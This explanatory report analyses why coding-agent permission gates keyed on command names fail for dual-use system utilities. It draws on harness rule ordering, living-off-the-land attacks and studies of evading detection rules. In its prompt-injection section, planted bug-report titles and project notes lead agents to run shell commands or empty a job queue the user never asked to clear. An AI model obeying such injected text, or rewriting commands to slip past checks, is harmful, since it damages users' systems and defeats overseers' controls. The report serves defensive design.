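# Why agent permission rules based on command names fail for dual-use system utilities

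## How an agent runs a shell command and where permission is decided

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming and system administration largely on its own by running commands in a terminal. It consists of a language model, which generates the next step as text, and a harness, the software that carries out the step and returns the result to the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) divides the source code of eleven harnesses into seven subsystems, one of which determines "what runs, what asks, what is forbidden". This subsystem varies widely between harnesses. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about a hundred lines, it only limits cost and the number of steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines written rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files,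 network and processes a program can reach.

The permission gate is the part of a harness that determines whether a command may run. Many commands call utilities, which are programs that ship with an operating system or are commonly installed on one. For example, `ls` lists a folder's contents, `sort` puts lines in order, and `curl` transfers data to and from web addresses. The simplest rule for a gate is to decide by the utility's name. This causes problems because many utilities are dual-use, meaning that their documented functions can serve ordinary work in one call and do harm in another.

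### From the model's text to the operating system

Suppose a user asks an agent which Python files a project contains. The model might propose this line:

`find src -name '*.py'`

Between the proposal and the answer, the line passes through several hands, and each has different information to work from.

| Stage | What it works from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The conversation and earlier output | Writes the line |
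| Permission gate | The line, or words parsed from it | `find`, a folder name, a test, a quoted pattern |
| Shell | The line, plus variables, file names and the working directory | Strips the quotation marks and starts `find` |
| Program | Arguments, environment, working directory | Searches `src` for names that fit the pattern |
| Kernel | System calls from a running process | Reads folders and file details under `src` |

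Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes how developers can give the company's Claude models a terminal. The model replies with structured text that names a command, and the developer's application, rather than the model, runs it in a session of Bash, a common shell, and sends back the output. The application also controls the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks. It keeps one session alive between calls, so the working directory (the folder in which a command runs by default) and any variables from earlier commands carry over. The same command can therefore act on different files at different points in a conversation.

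Gates process the command line differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matches its rules against the command text. According to Anthropic, it first splits a line that chains several commands into its parts and strips certain wrappers, such as a timer placed in front of the real command. Codex compares lists of words instead. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the script contains variables, wildcards, loops or redirections, Codex treats it as a single call to the shell. A shell is an interpreter, a program that runs code given to it, so Codex then applies its rules to the interpreter with the entire script as its argument.

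This caution is justified because the shell rewrites the line before any program starts. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) specifies the order. The shell breaks its input into words and operators and parses these into commands. It then expands the words, performs and removes redirections, and executes the program with the remaining arguments. Expansion causes most of the difficulty for a gate. It replaces a variable's name with its value, a wildcard with the names of matching files, and an embedded command with its output. In the example, the quotation marks keep the shell from expanding the asterisk, so `find` receives the pattern as written. Without them, the shell would substitute the names of any Python files in the working directory, and a gate that had read only the line would not have those names.

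The command finally runs as an invocation, which is one call of a program with its arguments, environment and working directory. The program name comes first and the arguments follow. The Open Group defines an option as an argument that generally changes a utility's default behaviour, and an operand as one that generally supplies an object for the utility to work on, such as the folder `src`. In redirection, the shell connects a command's input or output to a file, so the file's name never appears among the program's arguments. The environment is a set of named values that a program receives from whatever started it, including PATH, the list of folders where the system looks for programs. A running program is a process, and any process it starts is its child.

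To access the disk or the network, an ordinary process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. `find` examines files with calls named `stat` and `lstat`; other calls open files, remove them, start programs or open network connections. By this stage all expansion is finished, and the kernel receives a request about a specific file, with no information about the task behind it. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the harness evaluates permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, whereas the kernel enforces sandbox limits on a shell command and all its child processes while they run.

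### One program that lists and deletes

By default, `find` prints the names of the files it matches. Its manual page, *find(1)*, also documents actions that delete every match, run a program the caller chooses on the matches, or write the results to a file. `find` creates that file if it doesn't exist and empties it first if it does. These are intended features that people use every day for ordinary work such as clearing out old build files.

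The effect of an invocation is what it changes or discloses, including the files it reads or writes, the programs it starts and the data it sends. The same command name, `find`, can list files on the screen or empty a folder. The effect depends on the order of the arguments as well as which ones are present. Most of what follows the folder name is an expression, a small query that `find` evaluates from left to right for each file. If `-delete` comes after a test for the file's name, `find` deletes the files that pass the test. If `-delete` comes first, `find` tries to delete everything below the starting folder, a mistake common enough that the manual page warns about it.

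The longer GNU manual repeats the warning and suggests a trial run that only prints the matches. However, the trial run can skip a folder that the real run includes. `find` has an action that skips a folder, but deletion disables it because deletion makes `find` process a folder's contents before the folder itself. The user can avoid this mismatch by requesting the same processing order in both runs.

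A harness can classify a command by the program's name, by its arguments, or by the judgement of an approver who reads the whole line. It can also limit what the command can reach instead of predicting its effect. The verdict of a name-based rule depends only on which program the agent calls, while an argument-aware rule also takes account of options, operands and redirections. Either kind of rule can produce a false allow, which lets through a command whose effect breaks the policy, or a needless stop, which refuses a harmless command or sends it for approval. A name-based rule for `find` will make one error or the other, because it must treat listing files and deleting them alike.

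### Deny, ask and allow

Most written rules for agents are divided into three lists. An allowlist contains commands that run without approval, a denylist contains commands the harness refuses, and an ask list contains commands the harness sends to an approver. One command can match entries on more than one list, so the outcome depends on the order in which the harness checks the lists as well as on their contents.

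Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a user denies every command that begins with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud, and allows one that lists stored files, but the listing command stays blocked. Codex gets the same result by collecting all the matching rules and applying the strictest, with "forbidden" above "prompt" and "prompt" above "allow". In Codex, "allow" also lets the command run outside the sandbox.

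Docker's configuration for agents checks deny entries first, then allow, then ask. A matching allow entry therefore overrides an ask entry, and Docker advises users who want a confirmation to narrow or remove the allow entry. Suppose a user allows all `git` commands but puts `git push`, which uploads work to a shared server, on the ask list. With the same lists, Claude Code and Codex would ask before the push, while under Docker's order it would run without confirmation.

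A default applies to commands that match no entry. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running them, except for a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only. `find` is in that set, but Claude Code still prompts if the invocation would delete files, write files or run another program, even when a general allow entry covers `find`. This rule therefore depends on the command's arguments as well as its name. The sample code in the developer guide is cruder. It accepts nine program names, including `find`, and rejects some shell operators, but it doesn't check what `find` would do. Anthropic describes that check as "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and tells developers to rely on isolation, by running the whole session in a container or virtual machine.

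### Why the gate cannot take a command on trust

An agent can make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. It may run a deletion before the test that should have limited it, or run a correct command in the wrong folder because an earlier step changed the working directory. Course slides from UT Austin reduce any permission system to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. In the slides, the first is settled by limits that hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing", and the second by approval rules. The slides treat prompt fatigue as a problem with approval rules.

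The other danger is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads steers it towards actions its user did not ask for. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces how such text gets in. At every turn the harness gives the model instructions, project files, past exchanges and tool descriptions to read, and it adds the result of each action to the material for the next turn. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can try to influence the next command. In one case the paper cites, text planted in the titles of bug reports led an agent to run shell commands in a copy of the workflow that Cline, a coding agent project, uses to sort incoming reports.

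Injected text doesn't have to look like an attack. In a task that Zhu and colleagues built, the user asks the agent to fix how a job scheduler retries failed jobs, and the project's maintenance notes list emptying the job queue as a required step. An agent that relies on the notes will propose emptying the queue to complete the fix and, if asked, will give a plausible reason for it.

A gate cannot treat a proposed command as benign by default, because a deletion the user wanted, one the model got wrong and one a stranger planted can be identical, character for character. The model's explanation is weak evidence, since anything that misled the model about the command has probably shaped the explanation too. The decision also has to be made outside the model. If the model could grant its own permissions, text that steered the model would steer the permissions too. Anthropic says of Claude Code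 that instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness permits.

### Which controls harnesses have

Before measuring attacks and completed work on six harnesses, Zhu and colleagues also surveyed how common such controls are. They covered 40 coding harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed. They used documentation, command-line materials and, where available, source code up to the end of August 2026. They included only open-source projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, so the survey describes popular tools.

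From this material the researchers derived ten mechanisms. Eight restrict or screen what an agent does: command allowlists, command denylists, network isolation, limits on file paths, read-only modes, permissions for external tools, filters for prompt injection, and checks on whether the user trusts a project's configuration. The ninth, audit logging, keeps a record for later. The tenth, auto-approve, removes a safeguard by skipping confirmations. The researchers counted sandboxes under the restrictions they enforce, not as a separate category.

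Two researchers and three language models independently rated whether each of 40 harnesses had each of ten mechanisms, for a total of 400 cases. A majority agreed on all but 18, which human reviewers decided. The mechanism was confirmed present in 205 cases and absent in 83, while 112 remained unresolved for lack of clear evidence. Closed products were much harder to judge, with 69 of 130 cases unresolved, compared with 43 of 270 for open-source harnesses.

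Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off by default and 96 are on. However, some of these mechanisms don't restrict the agent. Thirty are auto-approve, which removes a safeguard when turned on, so it is better that 26 of them are off by default. Another 22 are audit logging, which is usually on but doesn't block actions. Excluding both leaves 153 confirmed restrictions and filters, of which 81 are off by default, still slightly more than half. Read-only mode is the extreme case, off by default in 30 of the 31 harnesses that have it.

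The survey's categories are too coarse to show how harnesses classify commands. A harness is counted as having a command allowlist whether the entries are bare program names or patterns that examine every argument. The counts therefore show that command lists are common in these products, but not how many of the lists can distinguish a `find` that lists files from a `find` that deletes them.

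## The record of attacks carried out with legitimate system programs

Attackers exploit the same flexibility that lets `find` both list and delete files. Security researchers use the term "living off the land" for attacks carried out with programs already on the victim's system. The public record of these attacks helps show how well a program's name predicts what a call to it will do.

### From a conference talk to two catalogues

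Researchers usually trace the phrase "living off the land" to Campbell and Graeber (2013), a DerbyCon security conference talk titled *Living Off the Land*. Both speakers had worked on US government red teams, which break into networks to test their defences. On a long test they had to hide from antivirus software, allowlists that block unknown programs, and administrators hunting for intruders. They argued that the easiest way to hide on a Windows network was to use the tools Microsoft already supplied. Administrators knew PowerShell (a shell and scripting language), Wmic (which queries and manages Windows machines) and Netsh (which configures the network). With these tools and attacker-supplied scripts that ran in PowerShell, the speakers promised to log keystrokes, capture traffic and move on to other computers, "all without introducing a single binary".

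Attackers were using legitimate system programs before the phrase "living off the land" existed. A Symantec white paper, now hosted by Broadcom, dates such strategies back decades, "especially on Unix systems", and describes their spread on Windows as the newer trend. Defenders had also taken up the idea by 2016, when DerbyCon's *Living Off the Land 2* proposed that investigators work mostly with tools already on a suspect machine, so that an intruder would be less likely to notice them.

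The term LOLBin, short for living-off-the-land binary, came out of a Twitter discussion about what to call programs that attackers use beyond their original purpose. Philip Goh proposed it, and 69% of voters approved it in an informal internet poll. LOLBAS, the main catalogue of these programs for Windows, began as a few lists in a personal repository and then moved to a project site, where Oddvar Moe and other volunteers maintain it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the LOLBAS repository to 8 June 2018. The repository of GTFOBins, the equivalent catalogue for Unix-like systems, is 18 days older.

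### One name, several functions

GTFOBins has one file for each program, named after it. The file lists the functions the program can serve for an attacker, with an example of each. There are eleven functions in GTFOBins:

- starting an interactive shell, or running a single command
- opening a shell to a remote attacker, either by connecting out or by waiting for a connection
- reading files and writing files
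- uploading data and downloading it
- loading a code library
- raising privileges
- inheriting the functions of another program

One program can have several of these functions. Bash is listed under seven, including file reading, writing, uploading and downloading, while `base64`, which converts data to and from plain text, is listed only under file reading.

Each function also has a context, which describes the rights involved. In the unprivileged context, any user can perform the function. The other three contexts involve extra rights: `sudo` runs a program as an administrator, the SUID bit on a program file makes the program run with the file owner's rights, and capabilities exempt a program from particular kernel checks.

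An unprivileged GTFOBins entry for reading files matters when a user is restricted to certain programs. Without that restriction, a user who may read a file can open it with any number of programs. Suppose an administrator lets a colleague run only one utility through `sudo`. This is an allowlist with a single name on it, and if the utility can start a shell, the colleague can run anything as an administrator. GTFOBins covers programs that can bypass local security restrictions "in misconfigured systems", and this rule is such a misconfiguration. An agent behind a gate that allows programs by name is in much the same position as the colleague.

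LOLBAS arranges its entries by use. The entry for Certutil, a Windows program for handling certificates, describes seven uses in four categories: three download a file, two decode a file, one encodes a file, and one saves a download in a hidden stream attached to another file. For each use, LOLBAS also records the rights needed, the Windows versions it works on, and a code from MITRE ATT&CK, a public classification of attack techniques. Certutil's seven uses carry four different codes. Because the codes apply to individual uses rather than to the program, a rule based on the program's name cannot distinguish between them.

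Neither catalogue would make a complete denylist, because both list what helps an intruder and a gate also has to deal with accidents. LOLBAS lists only files that are signed by Microsoft and have "unexpected" functionality that would be useful to an attacker. Its maintainers don't consider intended uses interesting enough to document unless they bypass an application allowlist, so a program that does damage by doing its normal job can be missing. None of GTFOBins' eleven functions is deletion, although a mistaken deletion is one of the main things a user might fear from an agent.

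### Where dual use comes from

SANS, a security training organisation, says such programs are abundant because vendors design system tools to "provide the widest possible functionality to legitimate users". Over time, people half forget many of the features. Most of the functions in the catalogues come from five ordinary capabilities.

| Capability | Why ordinary users need it | What an attacker gains |
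|---|---|---|
| Broad file access | Archivers and converters must open whatever file the user names | Reading secrets, overwriting files |
| Network transfer | Many tools fetch updates, certificates or data | Bringing in malicious code, sending out stolen data |
| Starting a helper program | Tools hand work to editors, viewers and scripts | Running a chosen program behind a trusted name |
| Running embedded code | Small languages make tools flexible | Running arbitrary instructions |
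| Higher privileges | Some maintenance needs administrator rights | Any of the above, beyond the user's own rights |

File access is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't require a dangerous-looking feature. An encoder that can also decode will reproduce any file the account can read. Other programs disclose text when they try to load a file as their configuration and can't parse it. They print the offending line in an error message meant to help users find typing mistakes.

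Some programs that few people think of as transfer tools have network features. Apache's benchmarking program tests how a web server handles load by sending requests, sometimes with a file's contents inside, and receiving the replies. GTFOBins therefore lists it under both uploading and downloading. A rule that matches only `curl` would not cover it.

The name in a command is even less informative when the named program can start others, because the harmful program may not appear in the command at all. A download manager may run a program of the user's choice when a transfer ends, and a package manager may run one before an update. Many tools also show long text in a pager, a program for scrolling through pages, which can start other programs. GTFOBins calls this function "inherit" because the first program gains whatever the second can do.

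Interpreters such as shells obviously run code that a user gives them, but so do statistics packages, automation tools and build systems. Some of these tools read their instructions from a file in the project folder, so the same arguments can have a different effect after somebody edits that file.

Extra privileges increase the reach of the other four capabilities. An archiver that runs as an administrator can read files that its user cannot. A name-based rule cannot detect this either, because the program's name is the same whichever account runs it.

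Few of these capabilities are defects that a vendor could fix without breaking ordinary work. The best evidence comes from *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021), a large study of Windows malware that distinguished a program's standard functions from side effects that an attacker exploits. Netsh, for example, is supposed to change firewall rules, but it can also load a code library of the caller's choice. Non-standard uses of this kind made up less than 2% of the use the study measured. LOLBAS was set up to collect these unexpected uses, but malware mostly uses the programs as their makers intended, so removing obscure features would leave most of the problem in place.

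### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. In May 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners first warned about the group's use of built-in network administration tools (CISA, 2023). CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* gave a fuller account in February 2024. The agencies had confirmed intrusions at several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis, since its behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage.

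The group typically got in by exploiting flaws in internet-facing routers, firewalls and similar equipment. Once inside, its operators typed commands by hand and rarely used malware. CISA names 20 built-in tools and commands that they used to explore the networks. Many only report information, such as `whoami`, which prints the current account, `systeminfo`, which describes the machine, and `netstat`, which lists network connections. Others copy files, query event logs or manage the directory of user accounts, and two, `cmd` and PowerShell, are shells that can start any of the rest.

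The group combined such tools to steal passwords. A Windows network keeps account names, group memberships and scrambled passwords in a central database, which Windows locks while the server is running. The group used a built-in utility to take a snapshot of the disk, copied the database out of the snapshot with other built-in tools, and moved the copy elsewhere to crack the passwords. Administrators use the same snapshot utility for backups, and Barr-Smith and colleagues observed Gandcrab, a family of ransomware, using it to delete a victim's snapshots so that the victim could not restore the encrypted files.

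The agencies found signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. It returned to the same victims to keep its stolen credentials current. In one case it probably took the password database from three servers over four years, and in another it took the database twice in nine months.

In its summary of the first warning, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) gave three reasons why built-in tools helped the group stay hidden. Using them looks like normal Windows and network activity, doesn't trigger products that raise an alert when somebody installs third-party software, and leaves relatively little in the logs that Windows keeps by default. Administrators routinely run commands that list accounts or connections, so a defender who saw one would need to find out who ran it and what came next.

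The tools only partly explain how the operators stayed hidden. The operators also logged in with valid accounts, studied the victims' staff and routines in advance, and deleted selected log entries. In some instances they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. After their initial exploration they did very little, so defenders had little to notice. They also brought in some software of their own, including a program for extracting passwords and another for relaying traffic. Familiar program names did not expose the intruders, but nobody can say how much of the five years was due to the tools and how much to patience and stolen passwords.

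In joint guidance issued with the 2024 advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and its partners reported that Russian state actors also used the method against critical infrastructure. They described its use on Linux, macOS and cloud systems as well as Windows, and said that it was becoming more common overall.

### How common the practice is

Barr-Smith and colleagues set out to measure how often attackers use legitimate system programs, which case reports can't establish because investigators write up the cases they find interesting. They collected 31,805,549 program samples in nine datasets and obtained 16,048,202 behavioural reports from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and runs them in an isolated environment. Each report lists the commands and processes that a sample started. The researchers searched these lists for calls to system utilities and other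 legitimate administration tools, used the parameters to classify each call by purpose, and removed calls that the test environment itself had produced. They counted a sample if at least one such call remained.

| Samples | Behavioural reports collected | Share using such programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware, six datasets | about 15.8 million | 9.41% on average (5.42% to 12.72%) |
| Malware linked to advanced, often state-sponsored groups | 7,668 | 26.26% |
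| Harmless software | 158,763 | 2.05% |

The dataset for advanced groups covers only campaigns that security companies and governments chose to report publicly. Even so, its rate of legitimate system program use was more than twice that of ordinary malware, which is consistent with the view that these groups care more about staying unnoticed.

Many families of ordinary malware hardly used the utilities, while in a few families nearly every sample did. The researchers sorted the calls into nine purposes. The most frequent were running other code through a trusted program, gathering information, stopping other software and changing the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings. In malware from advanced groups, the most common utility was `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. The malware often used it as a timer by having the computer send test messages to itself,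 which takes a predictable amount of time, before going on to the next step. A reviewer who knew only that `ping` had run would have had no reason to suspect this.

The rate for harmless software limits what a defender can infer from a call to a built-in utility. Malware was about 4.6 times as likely as harmless software to use one of these programs. Suppose 100 programs in every 10,000 are malicious, and a defender blocks every program that calls a built-in utility. At the study's average rates, the defender would stop about 9 of the 100 malicious programs and about 203 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Barr-Smith and colleagues left out harmless samples that called the Windows installer, because these were legitimate installation packages. Counting them would have raised the harmless rate.

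Both malware and harmless software most often used trusted programs to run other code. Gathering information, changing the registry and arranging to run again later were more typical of malware, so the parameters carried some information that the program's name did not. A call to a utility is even weaker evidence of an attack when it comes from a coding agent than it was in this study, because an agent calls utilities in nearly every task.

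Most of the study's gaps would make the practice look rarer than it is. Some malware does nothing when it detects a test environment, so the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound. They also excluded attackers who type commands themselves, which leaves out most of what Volt Typhoon did. The study didn't cover Linux either, which is the more serious limitation for agents because many of them work in a Unix-style shell. GTFOBins shows what Unix utilities can do, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use them.

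Newer research has not replaced these numbers. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and Kurian (2025) call the threat "significant and growing", but they are concerned with a future form of it, in which attackers use language models already installed on a victim's computer. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) extends this idea to models that users may not know are built into their web browsers. It still cites the survey by Barr-Smith and colleagues for malware's use of ordinary system programs.

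Commercial sources give much higher percentages. Hive Security (2026), a security blog, repeats a figure from the vendor CrowdStrike that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2024 involved no malware, and adds that attackers "use Windows' own binaries instead". The percentage doesn't establish that, because an intruder who logs in to a cloud service with a stolen password and reads the victim's email uses neither malware nor a system utility. The figure also covers only what one company detected among its own customers, so comparing it with the 9.41% or the 26.26% can't show growth.

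## Why endpoint defences missed these programs

Companies tried to control the programs on their computers long before language models could use a terminal. Application allowlisting lets only approved programs start. Endpoint detection software watches the processes on a computer and raises an alert or blocks a process when its behaviour matches a written rule or resembles past attacks. Dual-use utilities cause problems for both defences, and researchers have measured some of the failures.

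### Allowlisting identifies the file

On Windows, administrators can restrict a computer to approved programs with AppLocker or with App Control for Business, the successor to Windows Defender Application Control. An AppLocker rule can identify a program by its publisher, its path (the program's location on the computer) or its file hash, according to Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules*. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so any change to the file changes the hash. For a publisher rule, Windows reads the file's digital signature and the product name and version number stored in the file, according to Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker*. Microsoft considers publisher rules easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than path rules.

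These checks work well against unfamiliar malware. If an attacker emails an employee a malicious program, the file has no approved signature, sits in the wrong folder and has an unknown hash, so Windows refuses to start it. The checks don't stop an attacker who uses Certutil, the Windows certificate program that can also download and decode files. Microsoft signed it, nobody has altered it, and it is in the folder where Windows put it. The signature shows that the program is genuine, but not whether a particular call decodes a certificate or malware. Barr-Smith and colleagues add that a valid signature may lead security products to trust a program more, and that some products may exempt such programs altogether.

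Microsoft documents this gap in its own controls. In the Microsoft blog post *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition*, paulberg (2025) names PowerShell, the build tool `msbuild` and the script runner `wscript` as legitimate programs that attackers can use to get round an allowlist. The post recommends blocking them unless the business absolutely needs them. Microsoft also publishes a longer list of such programs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert about this list, *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019), advised administrators to test the rules and apply them to any program they weren't using. The copy in BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) shows that by May 2022 the list included interpreters, debuggers and build tools.

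An administrator who follows this advice writes an allowlist and then adds a denylist on top of it. According to Microsoft's guide to the Essential Eight, the Australian government's set of baseline security measures, workstations need application control at all three maturity levels, and also Microsoft's recommended blocklist at levels two and three.

The exception for programs the business needs weakens this approach. A receptionist can manage without a debugger, but a software company cannot block its own build tools. Smart App Control, a Windows feature that blocks untrusted programs, also enforces Microsoft's recommended block rules with a few entries left out for compatibility, according to Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows*.

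Some entries on such lists reflect faults that a vendor can fix. Older versions of BGInfo, a Microsoft program that displays system details on the desktop, were vulnerable, and the latest version fixed the problem. An update cannot do the same for PowerShell, because its purpose is to run scripts. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* therefore tells administrators to examine each application thoroughly before they allow it. For an interpreter such as PowerShell, that would mean examining every script anyone might run.

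A name-based rule in an agent's permission gate is usually a weaker check than any of these endpoint defences. AppLocker identifies a particular file, whereas the gate compares a word in the command with a list and leaves the shell to locate the program. Verifying the program's signature would not be enough, because the genuine `find` can delete files as well as list them.

### Detection rules match known attacks

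Security software can still watch what a trusted program does after an allowlist lets it start. Barr-Smith and colleagues tested this with ten popular antivirus products, all of which advertised behavioural analysis. They used each of six Windows programs that can launch other code to start a reverse shell, which connects to an attacker's computer and runs the commands it receives. The tests ran on Windows 10 virtual machines, with the products up to date and connected to their makers' cloud services. The researchers disguised the reverse shell's code where necessary, to test whether the products recognised the way it was launched.

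In the first test, the products detected the attack in 4 of the 60 combinations of product and program. The researchers then sent the vendors technical details of every attack, more than 90 days before publication. Nine months after the first test, they repeated it with the same code, and the products detected the attack in 25 of the 60 combinations. Three products caught all six attacks, five caught between one and three, and two caught none.

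The researchers then changed or further disguised the reverse shell in some of the detected cases, but left the Windows program's command line unchanged. The attack succeeded in 19 of the 25 cases that the products had blocked, so only 6 of the original 60 combinations remained blocked. In those 19 cases, the vendors had taught their products to recognise the sample code they had received, but the products still missed the misuse of the Windows program.

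Some vendors told the researchers that they had trouble writing rules for these methods without causing false alarms. The test is several years old and covered only a few methods on one operating system, so it can't establish how well current products perform. The vendors' explanation is less dated, because administrators still use these programs for ordinary work.

Larger organisations also collect records from all their computers in a security information and event management (SIEM) system and run detection rules over them. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) examined how easily an attacker could avoid such rules. It used Sigma, a public collection of rules that a large community maintains and many organisations rely on, and took all 292 of its rules about newly started Windows processes as of 4 February 2021. In these rules, 45% of the search terms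 applied to the full command line, 29% to the path of the program and 10% to the path of the process that had started it.

For each rule, the researchers tried to reproduce the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine and confirm that the rule matched. They then looked for a different command line that did exactly the same thing without matching the rule or triggering any additional one.

| Result | Rules | Share |
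|---|---|---|
| Fully evadable | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evadable | 19 | 7% |
| Possibly evadable, but unconfirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Faulty, so excluded from the test | 12 | 4% |
| Remaining rules | 100 | 34% |

Every confirmed evasion came from rewriting the command line. Uetz and colleagues don't blame Sigma's maintainers, because rule writers usually start from one concrete attack and cannot foresee every way to write its command. A rule that covered every variation would also be too complex or too slow to run. The researchers therefore consider it practically impossible to fix the affected rules to catch everything.

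The count applies to rules, so it doesn't mean that 44% of intrusions would go unnoticed. An intruder usually takes many steps, and one match may be enough to start an investigation. But an intruder can also download the public rules and test commands against them in advance. Uetz and colleagues also count it as an evasion when somebody who has never heard of the rule happens to write the command differently. Coding agents will often do this, because a shell offers many ways to write the same action and nothing makes the model choose the one the rule's author had in mind.

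### Classifiers learn from labelled commands

A written rule misses variations its author did not think of, but a classifier trained on many examples may recognise them. In *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021), Ongun, Stokes and colleagues built such a classifier with data from Microsoft's commercial endpoint product. They wanted to improve on text-pattern matching, which they say usually produces many false alarms because administrators and developers use the same tools as attackers.

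Each example in the data joins the command line of a new process to that of its parent. The system splits this text at spaces and punctuation into tokens, such as program names, options and parts of file paths. A language-processing model, trained on millions of unlabelled command lines, converts each token into a list of numbers, so that tokens used in similar contexts get similar lists. The system combines these lists into one representation of the whole command, which the classifier uses to label the command as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack.

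Security analysts have to label the training data, and their time is expensive. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the system repeatedly selects the examples most useful for an analyst to label. It chose commands whose classification was uncertain or that looked unusual, then retrained the classifier with the new labels.

The classifier reached an average F1 score of 96%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged commands that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious commands that the classifier flags). With active learning, precision and recall both exceeded 97% for almost all classes in fewer than 30 rounds of labelling. This is good evidence that a full command line contains useful information that the program's name lacks.

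The researchers chose not to analyse sequences of commands because they believed that a single command line usually reveals misuse and that sequences would take more computing power to process. That choice suits attacks with a recognisable form, but it would miss harm that builds up over several steps, such as copying a private file into a shared folder and publishing the folder later. Analysts had classed commands in the training data as malicious or benign, so a developer's mistaken deletion would count as benign even if it destroyed a week's work.

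Uetz and colleagues built a classifier, AMIDES, that learns from the Sigma rules themselves and a record of harmless events, so nobody has to assemble a large set of attacks to train it. It runs alongside the ordinary rules and raises an alert when an event resembles a rule without matching it. It also shows the analyst which rules the command may have evaded.

Researchers tested AMIDES on four weeks of events from a company network with more than 50,000 users, and on 512 evasions they wrote by hand. At its default setting, it caught 70% of the evasions and missed roughly 150. It raised no false alerts, although harmless events outnumbered malicious ones by about 145,000 to one. AMIDES also depends on similarity to a known attack, so it cannot be expected to flag a harmful action that no rule resembles.

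More recent research has extended both methods. Oliveira and Café (2025), in *Supervised Learning Algorithm used for LOLBins detection in Linux Machines*, compared machine-learning techniques on Linux command lines, which are closer to what most coding agents write than the Windows data in the earlier studies. *From Texts to Rules* (2026) presents SIGMERGE, which uses language models to turn written threat reports into Sigma rules. The official Sigma collection has accepted four of its rules. This automation could shorten the delay between the discovery of an attack and a rule for it. However, an attacker may still be able to avoid the resulting Sigma rule by rewriting the command, as in the tests by Uetz and colleagues.

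### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's computers record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 84 hours to check one day's alerts.

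This is known as the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common attacks are to begin with. Catching all 10 malicious events would hardly help, since it would add only one true alert. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
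| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |

The table keeps the catch rate at 90%. In practice, a stricter threshold for raising an alert usually means missing more attacks as well.

A test with a high share of malicious examples can hide the problem. If half the commands in a test set are malicious, a classifier with 97% precision and 97% recall wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 30,000 false alerts a day in the company above. The classifier built by Ongun and colleagues may have a much lower false-alarm rate, but precision measured on a labelled sample applies only to samples with a similar mix of malicious and harmless commands. The AMIDES result is more informative for a working security team because the test kept malicious events about as rare as they are in the example company.

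### What the 2024 guidance found and advised

In February 2024, US and allied agencies published guidance on attacks that use built-in tools, alongside their account of Volt Typhoon. CISA (2024) and its partners based the guidance on their investigations of intrusions, work with industry and their own red-team exercises. CISA's red teams often used publicly known techniques for such attacks, and the defenders rarely detected them.

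| What the agencies found | What they advise |
|---|---|
| No record of normal activity to compare with | Establish which tools each account uses, how and when |
| Default logs with too little detail | Record command lines and other detailed activity, and store copies where an intruder cannot change them |
| Detection products with their standard settings, or too many alerts | Adjust the rules to the network and automate comparison with normal use |
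| Blanket permission for system tools | Allow programs according to a person's role and the machine's purpose |
| More administrative tools than the work requires | Choose a small set, then block the others or raise an alert when they run |

The agencies say that administrators commonly grant blanket permissions because they wrongly assume that a legitimate tool is safe to allow everywhere. Makers of endpoint products may assume so too. Some administrators ask for exemptions for the tools because they worry that the security product will block their work. The red teams often found system tools available to ordinary users who had no need for them. They also found that PsExec, a Microsoft program for running commands on other computers, had overly broad exceptions because administrators used it regularly.

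CISA and its partners advise defenders to judge how a program is used in a particular setting rather than judge the program in general. They say a typical business user will never open a command prompt, so an alert makes sense when one does. Accounts that control a whole Windows network should log in only to the servers that manage it. If a program normally runs under one account with one particular command line, any other use deserves attention. The agencies also recommend recording the usual order in which programs run, which gives defenders information that a single command lacks.

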